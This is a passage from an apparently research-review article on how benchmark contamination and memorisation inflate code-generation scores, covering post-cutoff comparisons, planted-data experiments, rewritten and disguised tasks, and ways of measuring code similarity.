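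The most direct test of whether models had memorised the fixes gave them only the code just before each change. They reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of the Verified tasks, depending on the model. Some of these passages were probably short enough to guess, and the researchers didn't run the test on other projects for comparison.

These figures measure how often models identify the right file, not how often they pass the tests. Finding the file is only one step in a repair, and a model can normally search the repository for it. Remembering its location may therefore save time without helping the model solve more tasks, so the 21-point gap doesn't show how much having seen a solution raises the score.

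### Before and after the training cutoff

A model can't have memorised the solution to a contest problem first published after its cutoff, the date its training data ends. The benchmark LiveCodeBench relies on this, collecting problems from programming contests and recording when each one came out. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model did worse on problems from the contest site LeetCode that appeared after their cutoffs.

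*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) found a similar drop for GPT-4o, whose pass rate fell from 52.0% to 32.8% on Java tasks and from 35.8% to 21.6% on Scala tasks. Its scores in OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer in training data, stayed low and stable. This is some evidence that the later tasks weren't just harder, although the OCaml and Haskell scores had less room to fall.

A drop after the cutoff can also appear when memorisation is impossible, so the drop alone doesn't show that a model remembered the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, asked five recent models to forecast events whose outcomes all became known after the models' cutoffs. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier events, probably because their general knowledge was more up to date for that period.

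Zhang and Stadie's solution is to subtract the drop that other models show over the same dates:

$$\text{jump} = (\text{target}_{\text{before}} - \text{target}_{\text{after}}) - (\text{control}_{\text{before}} - \text{control}_{\text{after}})$$

Each term is a pass rate, and the target is the model suspected of having seen the solutions. The control models all have cutoffs outside the period under study, so the target's cutoff should make no difference to them. If their pass rates also fall on problems released after that cutoff, those problems are probably harder.

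GPT-4o scored 9.0 points higher on about 200 LiveCodeBench problems from the 160 days before its October 2023 cutoff than on about 200 from the 160 days after. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap at its April 2024 cutoff was 9.5 points. Neither model had a statistically significant gap at the other dates tested. After an adjustment for problem difficulty, GPT-4o's result held up, but Claude's gap fell to 7.9 points, with a margin of error that just included zero.

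Newer models showed no clear effect on code. The jump was 0.5 points for GPT-5-Mini and −0.2 for a version of Kimi K2, each with a margin of error of about seven points. A version of DeepSeek-V3 had a jump of 5.1 points, but it had bigger jumps at dates before its cutoff. GPT-5's jump was −11.9 points, though having seen the problems is unlikely to have made it worse at them. The control models had improved more than GPT-5 on the later problems, so they were a poor basis for estimating how it would have scored without exposure. Zhang and Stadie found a jump for the more recent GPT-5.5, but on forecasting questions.

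GPT-4o's nine points are an average over all the problems from just before the cutoff, including any it hadn't seen, so they correspond to its exposure share times its recall advantage. If GPT-4o had seen half of those problems, its recall advantage would be about 18 points. The effect could be larger for older problems, whose solutions had more time to spread online. When Zhang and Stadie tried to extend the estimate to all problems before the cutoff, they got results from −10.5 to +17.2 points, depending on the trend they assumed.

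*AlgoBench* (2026) found that GPT-4o passed 82.4% of problems from 2020 but only 63.8% of those from 2024, a fall of 18.6 points. On rewritten versions of the problems, its pass rate fell by only 3.5 points between the same years. If that smaller fall reflects how much harder the problems became, familiarity with the original problems could account for the remaining 15 points or so.

If a model's scores don't drop on problems published after its training cutoff, that doesn't prove it hasn't seen the older ones. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a language model reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same algorithms still solved them. On the reworded versions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer did clearly worse on problems from after their cutoffs. Their training data hadn't changed, so the rewording had probably stopped them from recognising the older problems.

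Benchmarks of this kind also need a steady supply of new tasks. *Beyond Passing Tests* points out that LiveCodeBench's latest version ends in April 2025, so it has no post-cutoff tasks for models with later cutoffs. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) offers newer tasks, based on crashes in the Linux kernel. Gemini 3 Pro's patches were nearly identical to the developers' fixes more often for crashes from before its cutoff than for later ones. The two groups of crashes were broadly similar in the parts of the kernel involved and the size of the fixes. This suggests that a fairly recent model remembers some fixes, but a model can also produce a similar patch without remembering the original.

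Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, offers a rougher comparison by age. People have discussed the early puzzles online for about two decades and the later ones much less. Adikari and Herath (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, asked three inexpensive models to write programs for 992 of the puzzles and told them not to put in known answers. The models often wrote a fixed number instead of a calculation anyway. Those numbers were right 44.3% of the time for puzzles 1 to 100, but only 0.1% from puzzle 401 onwards.

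The models made up most of their answers. Only 92 of 1,843 were right, and 91 of those were for puzzles up to number 345. The study shows how quickly recall fades when a puzzle is less widely discussed. But the early puzzles are also the easiest, and a model may be able to work out a few of them without running any code. The study doesn't show how many of the 92 puzzles the models could have solved by calculation, which we would need to know to estimate the recall advantage.

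### Planting the answers

Researchers can establish cause and effect by adding benchmark answers to one copy of a model's training data and keeping everything else the same. Kocyigit and Yildirim did this in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) with four open models of up to 4 billion parameters. They continued each model's training on 25 billion tokens of text, code and mathematics. In one version, they mixed five copies each of the MBPP test tasks and a maths benchmark into the first 2 billion tokens.

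The exposed models' scores rose sharply at first, especially on MBPP, but by the end of the 25 billion tokens their advantage had almost disappeared. The researchers then gave both versions post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model answers. They used either worked examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and included none of the benchmarks' test questions. The exposed models moved ahead again, in nearly all cases by two to four points, which an audit before post-training would have missed.

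With reinforcement learning, the exposed models also did better on HumanEval, which hadn't been planted in their training data, so part of their gain may have been real improvement. On the other hand, MBPP had been public for years, so even the "clean" models may have seen it before the experiment began, which would make the study underestimate the effect. The margins of error don't account for variation between training runs.

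More copies have a much larger effect. The Hubble project trained models from scratch with questions from four benchmarks in the data, repeating some more often than others. Using its published results for a model with 8 billion parameters, Zhang and Stadie calculated these gains in accuracy:

| Copies in the training data | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 1.1 | 7.5 | 20.7 | 38.0 | 40.3 |

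These were multiple-choice questions, not programming tasks. A commercial model wouldn't necessarily gain 38 points on a typical HumanEval task, even though the task appears on GitHub 99 times. Developers filter out many duplicates, and commercial models train on far more text, which dilutes the effect of each copy. But larger models tend to memorise more. In Hubble's results, a model with 1 billion parameters gained much only when there were many copies.

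The gain from training on a test's answers may depend on the model seeing the exact text of the questions again. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* trained very small models on up to 3,162 copies of a maths test. Their scores fell to the level of models that had not seen the test when the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers.

### Training on equivalent tasks

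Copies in real training data are often looser, and a model can learn something useful from them. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, a revised version of their study of Olmo 3's training data, give detailed results for MBPP. They trained the model on half of a set of MBPP tasks, using either exact copies or equivalent tasks in different words, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on both halves and on HumanEval:

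| Training | MBPP, half seen in training | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Equivalent tasks | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

(The untrained model has a single MBPP score, which serves as the baseline for both halves.)

Training on exact copies of half the tasks helped mainly with that half, as one would expect if the model had memorised them. Training on equivalent tasks helped almost as much with the other half. Comparing seen with unseen tasks, as Riddell and colleagues did, would therefore show a gap of 14 points for exact copies but only 1.5 for equivalents. Yet the two kinds of training raised the overall score by similar amounts, about 9.5 points for exact copies and 8 for equivalents. Such a comparison can thus miss most of what exposure adds to a score.

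Whether those eight points are inflation depends partly on what else the model can now do. A model that has practised an MBPP task in several wordings, such as flattening nested lists, has the answer but has also learned how to do the task. The model's HumanEval score rose by nearly 12 points, so it seems to have become better at writing short Python functions in general. As a measure of that skill, much of the gain may be real, though the margins of error are large.

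The same kind of training looks much more like inflation on the reasoning benchmark MuSR, where scores rose by about 20 points but hardly improved on a related benchmark. The 22-point gain in the paper's abstract is for MuSR, not code. In a more realistic test, Spiesberger and colleagues trained three models on otherwise ordinary data, 5% of which was equivalents of MuSR problems. The models gained 13 to 17 points on the problems that had equivalents in the training data and 10 to 11 points on those that didn't.

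### How large the effect is

The estimates for code are easier to compare when gains on seen tasks are separate from gains in the overall score:

| Study | Comparison | Gain on seen tasks (points) | Gain in overall score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riddell and colleagues | StarCoderBase on MBPP, with and without a match | 37 | 8 |
| Zhang and Stadie | GPT-4o before and after its cutoff | Unknown | 9 |
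| Zhang and Stadie | GPT-5-Mini before and after its cutoff | Unknown | About 0 |
| Kocyigit and Yildirim | Five planted copies, after post-training | 2–4 | 2–4 |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | Exact copies of half the MBPP tasks | 17 | 9.5 |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | Equivalents of half the MBPP tasks | 9 | 8 |

Researchers controlled the exposure only in the experiments in the last three rows, where the gain on seen tasks was 2 to 17 points. Zhang and Stadie's method can also isolate a causal effect, but only if the control models would have followed the same trend as the target, an assumption that failed for GPT-5. Riddell and colleagues' 37 points come from an observational study of a 2023 model and probably include some reuse. A reasonable range for the gain in the overall score is zero to ten points, because in most of these cases the model had seen only part of the benchmark.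 A model that had seen exact copies of every task could gain more.

This range may not apply to today's best models or to repository repairs. It comes from training models of 7 billion parameters or fewer on planted copies of programming tasks, all of them short functions. Nobody has yet produced a comparable estimate for SWE-bench.

A model that would pass 95% of a benchmark's tasks without having seen the solutions can gain at most five percentage points from having seen them. The best models therefore have little to gain from exposure to easy benchmarks such as HumanEval.

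SWE-bench Verified is different, because some of its tests require details that even an excellent programmer couldn't work out. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that the top score recorded by the testing company Vals AI had reached 97% (485 of 500 tasks) by September 2026. OpenAI's engineers had judged 82 tasks faulty, so at least 67 of those passes were on faulty tasks. Recall on those 67 would have added about 13 points to the score if the model needed its memory for all of them, and nothing if it guessed the missing details or inferred them from the repository.

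## Do models fall back on a known solution when the task changes?

Suppose a task changes from adding up the even numbers in a list to adding up the numbers at even positions. For the list [3, 4, 6], the right answer is now 9, because the 3 and the 6 are at even positions (0 and 2). A model that works from the new description might write `sum(xs[::2])`, which adds every second number, starting with the first. If it repeats the old solution, `sum(x for x in xs if x % 2 == 0)`, the code will return 10, the sum of 4 and 6.

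Rewritten tasks like this one test whether recall hides weak reasoning. An answer of 10 would suggest that a model had repeated the old solution, but it wouldn't be proof, because people who skim a question also sometimes answer the one they expected.

### Codex and the missing instructions

*Codex Hacks HackerRank* (Karmakar, D'Ambros and colleagues, 2022), one of the first studies of this kind, tested OpenAI's Codex on 115 Python problems from HackerRank, a website that tests programmers' skills. Codex solved 111 of them without being shown any examples. The researchers then removed the instructions on how the program should read its input and format its output from 100 problems, and 84 of Codex's programs still matched the missing instructions.

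For another test they picked 88 problems whose first sentence doesn't say what the program should do, and gave Codex only that sentence. It wrote a full, correct solution to 33 of them. The first sentence of one problem is about a Dr John Wesley, who has a spreadsheet of students' IDs, marks, classes and names. Codex wrote a program that calculated the average mark, which is what the rest of the problem asks for. An average is a fairly natural guess, but the program also read its input in exactly the format HackerRank uses, which would be very hard to guess.

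This is strong evidence that Codex had memorised many of the problems, but it doesn't show that Codex couldn't have solved them otherwise. So the researchers also changed the task in 20 of the problems, and Codex failed 17 of the 20 variants. When they changed a problem from finding the sum of a set of numbers to finding their product, Codex still wrote the program for the sum. They report that it "often" wrote the original solution, but they don't give a number.

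Their other experiments weaken the case that memorisation caused the 17 failures. Codex could write a function for XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, but not for related operations such as NAND. The XOR task came from HumanEval, which OpenAI had kept out of Codex's training data, so Codex can't have been falling back on a memorised answer to that task. It did much better with variants of Fizz Buzz, a famous interview exercise about numbers divisible by three and five, and handled almost every change to the two divisors. Codex was a fairly weak model, which may be enough to explain many of its failures on the variants.

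A year later, *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems* (2023) described similar mistakes. Reversing the required output order in one simple problem cut the share of correct programs from 71% to 40%, although sorting in either order is a common exercise. Some programs still solved the original problem.

More recent models can also solve a familiar task without much of its description. According to *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026), leaving details out of HumanEval's descriptions lowered the scores of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 by only about 9.7%. The study suggests that function names and inputs act as cues that help models retrieve a known solution. But a good function name also helps a programmer who has never seen the task, so this result is weaker evidence of memory than Codex's 33 solutions.

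### One change of logic at a time

*Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, the study that calls memorisation harmful only when a model fails to adapt to a changed task, took much more care to keep the new tasks as easy as the old ones. Zhang and colleagues rewrote all 378 tasks in MBPP+, a version of MBPP, and all 1,140 in BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark whose tasks make more use of code libraries. They made each new task in four steps:

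1. GPT-5 changed one piece of logic in the reference solution. It kept the function's inputs the same and added no extra `if` statements.
2. GPT-5 then wrote a new description to match the changed code, keeping as much of the original wording as it could.
3. As a separate judge, GPT-5 checked that the description matched the code and that the new task was about as hard as the old one. The researchers also ran the new solution against a new set of tests.
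4. Four experienced Python programmers reviewed every pair of tasks without knowing how any model had done on them.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a fairly large coding model, solved two benchmark tasks but failed the rewritten version of each. The first task, from MBPP+, asks for a number in binary, so that 8 becomes "1000". The rewritten version asks for the digits in reverse order, so that 8 becomes "0001". The second task, from BigCodeBench, asks for the largest numbers in a list. The rewritten version asks for the smallest, which changes one word of the solution, from `nlargest` to `nsmallest`.

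The programmers judged 91% of the rewritten MBPP+ tasks and 79% of the rewritten BigCodeBench tasks to be about as hard as the originals. They split the rest almost evenly between easier and harder. This makes a large overall bias in difficulty unlikely, though it doesn't guarantee that the tasks are equally hard.

To summarise the results, Zhang and colleagues multiply two quantities. The first is how closely the model's answers to the rewritten tasks resemble the *original* reference solutions, on a scale from 0 to 1. They average two measures of this, one comparing the structure of the programs and the other counting the edits that would turn one into the other. The second is the share of its original pass rate that the model loses:

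$$\text{drop} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{pass rate on rewritten tasks}}{\text{pass rate on original tasks}}\right)$$

$$\text{harmful memorisation index} = \text{average similarity} \times \text{drop}$$

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, passed 30.8% of the original BigCodeBench tasks and about 17.1% of the rewritten ones, a relative drop of 0.4444. Its answers had an average similarity of 0.2132 to the original solutions, so its index is 0.2132 × 0.4444 = 0.0947. The index is useful mainly for comparing models on the same benchmark. It doesn't mean that the model fell back on old solutions in 9.47% of tasks.

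### Easy tasks and hard ones

Models can be sensitive to wording, and GPT-5 had written all the new descriptions. Zhang and colleagues therefore also had it reword the original descriptions without changing what the code should do. For the Qwen-2.5 models, the average drop on MBPP+ was 0.000 after rewording and 0.118 after a change of logic. On BigCodeBench the averages were 0.054 and 0.459. The new wording can therefore explain very little of the fall. These are the pass rates for the smallest and largest models that the researchers compared on each benchmark:

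| Model and benchmark | Original | Reworded | Rewritten | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, MBPP+ | 40.2% | 41.8% | 29.4% | 0.072 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, MBPP+ | 75.1% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 0.000 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, BigCodeBench | 22.8% | 23.6% | 9.6% | 0.144 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, BigCodeBench | 44.0% | 40.7% | 27.0% | 0.114 |

The largest model did slightly better on the rewritten MBPP+ tasks than on the originals. It had very probably seen many of MBPP's public solutions, but it could evidently solve new versions too. This supports the defender's reply that a model may remember a solution and also be able to work one out. Recall doesn't seem to hide weak reasoning on easy tasks, at least for this model.

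On BigCodeBench, the same model lost nearly 40% of its pass rate. Llama-3.1-70B shows the same pattern, with an index of zero on MBPP+ and 0.088 on BigCodeBench. One explanation is that models fall back on familiar code when a task is near the limit of their ability. *The Imitation Game* (2026) suggests something similar about Codeforces problems. As the problems got harder, a model increasingly tried to reconstruct code when it could have reasoned directly about the answer.

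On MBPP+, models had the most trouble when the rewriting altered a condition or a limit, such as which items a loop should visit. The change from even numbers to even positions is probably of this kind. Qwen-2.5-14B passed 64.0% of the 86 original tasks in this group and 48.8% of the rewritten ones. When the rewriting reversed the logic, for example by asking for a minimum instead of a maximum, its pass rate rose from 72.1% to 80.9%. If the model had only been repeating old solutions, its pass rate should have fallen on the reversed tasks as well.

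### Does training on solutions make it worse?

Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways of training a model further. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to reproduce reference solutions, while reinforcement learning rewards it for any code that passes the tests. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on four-fifths of BigCodeBench and tested them on the other fifth. Supervised fine-tuning raised the pass rate on the original tasks from 25.9% to 27.6%, but it also raised the index from 0.072 to 0.182. Reinforcement learning raised the pass rate to 26.8% and the index to 0.080.

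The increase in the index looks alarming, but very little of it comes from extra failures. The test set has 228 tasks, so the percentages work out as follows:

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Original tasks passed | Rewritten tasks passed | Similarity to old solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 59 | 37 | 0.192 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 63 | 35 | 0.409 |
| After reinforcement learning | 61 | 39 | 0.222 |

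The model solved only two fewer rewritten tasks after supervised fine-tuning, a difference that could easily be chance. The index rose mostly because the similarity doubled, and a model trained to imitate reference solutions will write code that looks more like them. The Qwen models showed the same contrast between the two methods, so the effect on the index is probably real, but it is much less clear that supervised fine-tuning made the models worse at adapting.

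### What the index can miss

A correct answer to a rewritten task also resembles the original solution, because only one piece of logic has changed. The index averages similarity over right and wrong answers, so it can't be used to separate this harmless similarity from cases where a model wrongly reuses the original solution.

Two models can have the same index even if only one of them keeps falling back on old solutions. Suppose each model solves all ten original tasks but only six of the rewritten versions, a drop of 0.4. The first model's four wrong answers are almost copies of the old solutions, with a similarity of 0.95, while its six right answers have a similarity of only 0.2. The second model's wrong answers have a similarity of 0.05, and its right answers 0.8. Both models have an average similarity of 0.5 and an index of 0.2.

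Zhang and colleagues also report a version that avoids this problem. It includes only tasks where the model solved the original, and counts similarity only where the model failed the rewritten version. The first model would score 0.38 and the second 0.02. This version also has a weakness, because a model's success on any one task is partly luck. A model with a 60% chance of solving any task, original or rewritten, would fail 40% of the rewritten versions of tasks it had solved, even if it had memorised nothing.

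Neither version shows that a wrong answer does what the old task required. A model might correctly switch from `nlargest` to `nsmallest` and then make an unrelated mistake, and its failed program would still closely resemble the original. Running the failed programs on the original tasks' tests would be a better check, because a program that returns 10 for [3, 4, 6] is solving the old problem however its code is written.

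The large drop on BigCodeBench may also have causes unrelated to memorisation. For MBPP+, the researchers reused the original test inputs and recalculated the correct outputs, but for BigCodeBench they had to build new tests. If the new tests are stricter, even a model that adapted well would score lower. The rewording experiment doesn't rule this out, because it used the original tests.

A high index also doesn't show that a model was exposed to the original task. Zhang and colleagues say this, and their fine-tuning experiment illustrates it, since the index rose on tasks that weren't in the fine-tuning data. A model may have learned a general habit, such as sorting from smallest to largest, and kept to it when the description asked for the opposite.

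A model can also know a method well and still fail when the setting changes. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, distinguish reciting a stored program from retrieving an algorithm, where the model knows how the method works and can write it in a form it hasn't seen. They asked 15 models to implement 77 standard algorithms in seven programming languages. The models passed 41.2% of the tasks on average, although they had almost certainly seen all the algorithms in training.

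Some tasks involved networks of points joined by links. Pass rates were more than 10 percentage points lower when Maveli and colleagues supplied a network as a grid of numbers than when they supplied it as a list of links. The algorithm was the same, so the models weren't giving the answer to a different problem. Some failures were quite minor. In one task, GPT-4o-mini found the right links but failed because it didn't sort them. Someone testing models on a rewritten benchmark could easily mistake errors like these for signs of memorisation.

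### Changing the words but not the task

Another approach is to change the description or the code without changing the correct behaviour. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learned or Memorized?*, testing eight open coding models on 19 benchmarks. They expected a model that had memorised an answer to fail suddenly when the input no longer looked familiar, and a model that understood the task to get worse only gradually.

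Each task described in English had five increasingly distant paraphrases. In tasks that start from existing code, more and more of the variables were given random names. A model's sensitivity was defined as its largest loss of performance between consecutive levels of disturbance.

StarCoder had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a benchmark of programming problems, far above its other scores. APPS was part of its training data, so the method seems to have worked in this case. But the training data also included another benchmark, CodeContests, where StarCoder's sensitivity wasn't unusual, so exposure doesn't reliably lead to high sensitivity.

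Sensitivity was surprisingly low on two benchmarks that many researchers suspect models have seen. On Defects4J, a widely used set of bugs from Java projects, it was 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other repair benchmarks. On CVEFixes, a collection of fixes for known security flaws, it was below 0.1. Djiré and colleagues take this as a sign that models may have learned to generalise from these benchmarks and not merely memorised them.

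Low sensitivity alone doesn't support that conclusion. If the even-numbers task is reworded as "return the total of all the even values", the memorised line is still correct. A model that recognises the reworded task can repeat the line and pass every time, so its sensitivity will be zero. Rewording a task can show whether a model still recognises it, but not what the model would do if the task required a different solution.

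Djiré and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. If a bug appears in the training data many times with small variations, a model may learn to tolerate small changes around it but still be unable to handle different bugs. They suggest this may have happened with Defects4J and CVEFixes. They add that renaming variables, the only change they made to code, may be too mild to disrupt a strong memory.

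Their sensitivity measure can also hide a large loss. A model whose performance fell from perfect to zero in five equal steps would have a sensitivity of only 0.2. A model that gave the same useless answer at every level would have a sensitivity of zero, so a low figure means little unless the model also does the task well.

High sensitivity is also ambiguous, because a model may just not understand the new wording. *When Words Change the Model* (2025) retold some well-known planning problems as different stories. None of GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 produced a valid schedule for either altered version of one problem, possibly because the new text never used the word "schedule". In another problem, all three recognised a standard type of number grid that the new story didn't name.

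### Repositories in disguise

A much stronger disguise does affect recent models. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models the bugs from SWE-bench Verified in repositories that looked unfamiliar. To check first how much the models remembered, reviewers gave a model a task's ID and a little of the bug report, then revealed more of the report step by step and looked for details in the model's answers that they hadn't yet given it. Every model recalled patch lines or test details for more than 18% of the tasks.

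The researchers then changed the repositories in four ways. They reworded the bug report, replaced the project's own names for files, functions and classes, changed the order of the code within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without fixing it. A translation program kept the new names consistent, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite` everywhere, and converted each model's patch back before the usual tests ran. The pass rates were:

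| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Reworded bug report | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| New names | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Reordered code | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Rewritten code near the bug | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

Rewording the bug report made almost no difference, but the new names alone lowered each model's score by 6.0 to 7.4 points. A researcher who tried only the rewording might have concluded that these models weren't relying on familiarity. This is a good reason to doubt that low sensitivity on Defects4J and CVEFixes shows generalisation.

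The researchers also tested Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, but only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Its pass rate fell by 14.4 points with all four changes, the largest fall of any model. That fits with memory playing a part, although the researchers didn't test the other models on those 300 tasks separately.

Familiarity with a repository is different from remembering a fix. A programmer who has worked on Django for years would also be slower if somebody renamed everything in it, and most people would call that knowledge a skill. The models mainly seem to have had trouble finding their way around. More than 80% of their extra steps involved searching, reading and exploring, rather than editing or testing. For one Django bug, a model took 217 steps in the disguised repository and 37 in the original, and submitted the same patch both times.

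The new names might also make the tasks harder even for a model that hasn't memorised the solutions, because `QuerySet` hints at what the class does and its replacement, `LedgerSuite`, is misleading. To check this, Chen, Yang and colleagues applied all four changes to 110 bugs that appeared after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% of them both with and without the changes.

That result supports the researchers' explanation, but 17.27% of 110 is only 19 bugs. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise reduced GPT-5.4-mini's passes by about a quarter. The same proportional loss here would have been four or five bugs, which chance could easily hide. The newer bugs are also much harder for the model, so they may not show how the disguise affects easier ones.

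Even if familiarity explains the whole fall, the experiment doesn't show that models apply old fixes where they no longer work. The disguised bugs still need the same repair, so a model that has memorised the original patch can still use it once it finds the right place. Testing for that mistake would require changing what the fix has to do.

### Contest problems with a new answer

*AlgoBench* changes contest problems so that the original solution fails. A language model drafts each variant, which is kept only if the original solution gives wrong answers or exceeds the time or memory limit. A new reference solution must also agree with a slow but simple program that tries every possibility. Of 1,212 candidates, 598 passed all the checks.

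One original problem gives a fixed list of numbers and asks for the sums of various stretches of it. A program can calculate running totals once and find each sum with a single subtraction. In the altered version, the program must also add an amount to every number in a stretch, and report the largest number in a stretch instead of the sum. Running totals no longer work, and the new solution needs a more complex data structure called a lazy segment tree.

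GPT-5.4 passed 92.3% of the original problems and 55.8% of the variants. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 86.5% to 56.5%. These are large falls, but the variants are often inherently harder, as the lazy segment tree shows. The designers classed only about 27% of the variants they analysed as needing the same type of algorithm as the original, and pass rates were lower when the new algorithm differed more from the old one.

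A better measure of reliance on recall is how often a wrong program uses the old algorithm. GPT-5.4 used it in 19.2% of its wrong programs and Claude in 12.8%, or about 8.5% and 5.6% of all attempts. Even if all those attempts would otherwise have passed, falling back on the old algorithm would explain less than a quarter of either model's drop.

The automatic check may miss some cases. When the researchers read 400 of GPT-4o's failed programs, they attributed 42.3% to the old solution, while the automatic figure for that model was 19.7%. If the check missed as many for GPT-5.4, the old algorithm could explain about half of its fall. Using the old algorithm doesn't necessarily mean that the model memorised a program, since someone who knows a standard method may also use it where it doesn't apply.

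Telling the models to reason before writing code raised GPT-5.4's pass rate on the variants to 69.9% and Claude's to 74.1%, so they were able to solve some of the variants they had failed. A model may use a familiar method when it answers straight away but find the right one when it reasons first. A low score without this instruction may therefore reflect the test setup as much as the model's reasoning ability.

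Showing the models the original problem along with the variant also raised their pass rates, to 70.7% and 72.1%. *AlgoBench* warns that this can lead a model to copy the old algorithm, because the old algorithm's share of GPT-5.4's wrong programs rose from 19.2% to 27.5%. But GPT-5.4 also wrote fewer wrong programs, so its use of the old algorithm hardly changed as a share of all its attempts, at about 8%. The same calculation for Gemini 2.5 Flash gives a rise from 2% to 11%, which supports the warning.

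The numbers are too uncertain to support fine comparisons. The two newer models each attempted only 52 problems, and some results for older models come from just 11. Different tables give GPT-4o's pass rate on the variants as 39.6%, 50.0% and 72.7%. The tests also have gaps. In one variant, about choosing items to fit in a bag, every sampled program used a shortcut that the change was supposed to rule out, and still passed.

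Developers have released stronger models since then, including the three Claude models whose code Ding and colleagues found to closely match some existing projects. (Eight of the other models they tested never reached a 50% match on any project.) But the specifications in that study described the projects as they were, so a model that copied the original was also following instructions. Changing one important requirement in each specification would show whether those models follow the change or reproduce the original project.

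## Can recalled code be told apart from code worked out afresh?

If evaluators could tell which passing solutions were recalled, they could exclude those solutions and report a corrected score. They usually compare the model's code with the reference solution and treat close similarity as a sign of recall. Researchers measure similarity in several ways, each prone to different errors.

### Measuring likeness

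Text overlap counts the stretches of code that two programs share. Ding and colleagues, for example, looked for matching runs of 12 tokens. The line that adds up even numbers, `sum(x for x in xs if x % 2 == 0)`, has 14 tokens and so three such runs. All three include the list's name, so if a model repeats the line but calls the list `values` instead of `xs`, the overlap falls from 100% to zero. A single change matters less in a long program, but the measure can completely miss a copy with new names throughout.

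Structural comparison turns each program into a tree of its parts, such as a condition inside a loop, and compares the trees, so changing names makes little difference. But a loop that adds each even number to a running total has a different tree from a one-line version that does the same job. Programs that do different jobs can also have similar trees. For example, `x % 2 == 1` has almost the same tree as `x % 2 == 0` but picks out odd numbers instead of even ones.

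Execution comparison runs two programs on the same inputs and compares the results. It correctly matches a loop that adds the even numbers in a list with a one-line version, and rejects a program that adds the odd numbers. For a benchmark task, it cannot show whether the code was recalled, because every correct solution returns 10 for [3, 4, 6]. It can only help when nobody has told the model what the code should do, since instructions then can't explain why the programs behave the same way.

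A model judge is a language model that reads both programs and estimates how alike they are, or how likely it is that one came from memory. It can pick up details that formulas miss, such as an odd comment that appears in both. But its verdicts can change with the wording of its instructions.

To prove recall, researchers need to know how similar the code would have been if the model had never seen the original, even if they can measure similarity perfectly. The counterfactual definition of memorisation is based on this comparison.

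### Memorised logic in new wording

Meeus and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tested four open models in five programming languages. They compared two versions of each model, a target whose last stage of training included the code under study and a reference from before that stage.

They took functions of 10 to 50 lines from the training data and used a language model to pick out those with "meaningful logic", such as hard-coded business rules. Most of the samples had 5,000 functions. Both versions of each model were given a function's opening line and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, but not its docstring, so they had no explicit description of what the function should do.

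A coding agent then wrote ten sets of inputs for each function and ran the original alongside both models' versions. It compared their return values, errors, written files and calls to other software. Most real functions depend on other code, which the agent had to install or imitate. It reached a conclusion for about 90% of the functions, compared with 12.8% for a method without an agent.

Meeus and colleagues counted a function as functionally memorised if it met three conditions:

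1. The target's version behaved like the original on at least 80% of the inputs.
2. The two texts scored below 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of shared short sequences that runs from 0 to 1.
3. The reference's version did not reach 80%.

One function in the training data contained fixed values for particular cities. The target model's version had a BLEU score of only 0.26 but gave the same results on 80% of the inputs, while the reference model's version matched on none. A model is unlikely to have worked out those values from the function's opening line.

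Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the selected functions met all three conditions, depending on the model and the language. The largest model (32 billion parameters) had the highest rates, from 1.0% to 3.4%. For that model, text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution test flagged. Of the functions that text comparison did flag, 66.9% didn't behave like the original, and some of these shared only boilerplate or part of the code.

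These percentages can't be applied to benchmarks. The functions weren't benchmark tasks, and the researchers chose them because they contained logic that an owner might want to protect. Benchmark solutions may have many more copies online, and a benchmark also describes the task, which may help a model retrieve the solution.

The third condition matters because one reference model produced equivalent code for 6.3% of the C functions even before the extra training. It may have seen similar code earlier or guessed well, but without the comparison these cases would have looked like memorisation of the new data. The comparison is imperfect because the extra training also included other code, which may have made the target model better at programming.

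Some of what the study calls memorisation may be closer to reuse. Python functions that the largest model reproduced in behaviour but not in wording had an average of 83 functions with similar meaning in the training data, compared with 14 for functions it didn't reproduce. A model that has seen that many versions of a routine may have learned the routine itself rather than any one program.

### How often quicker detectors go wrong

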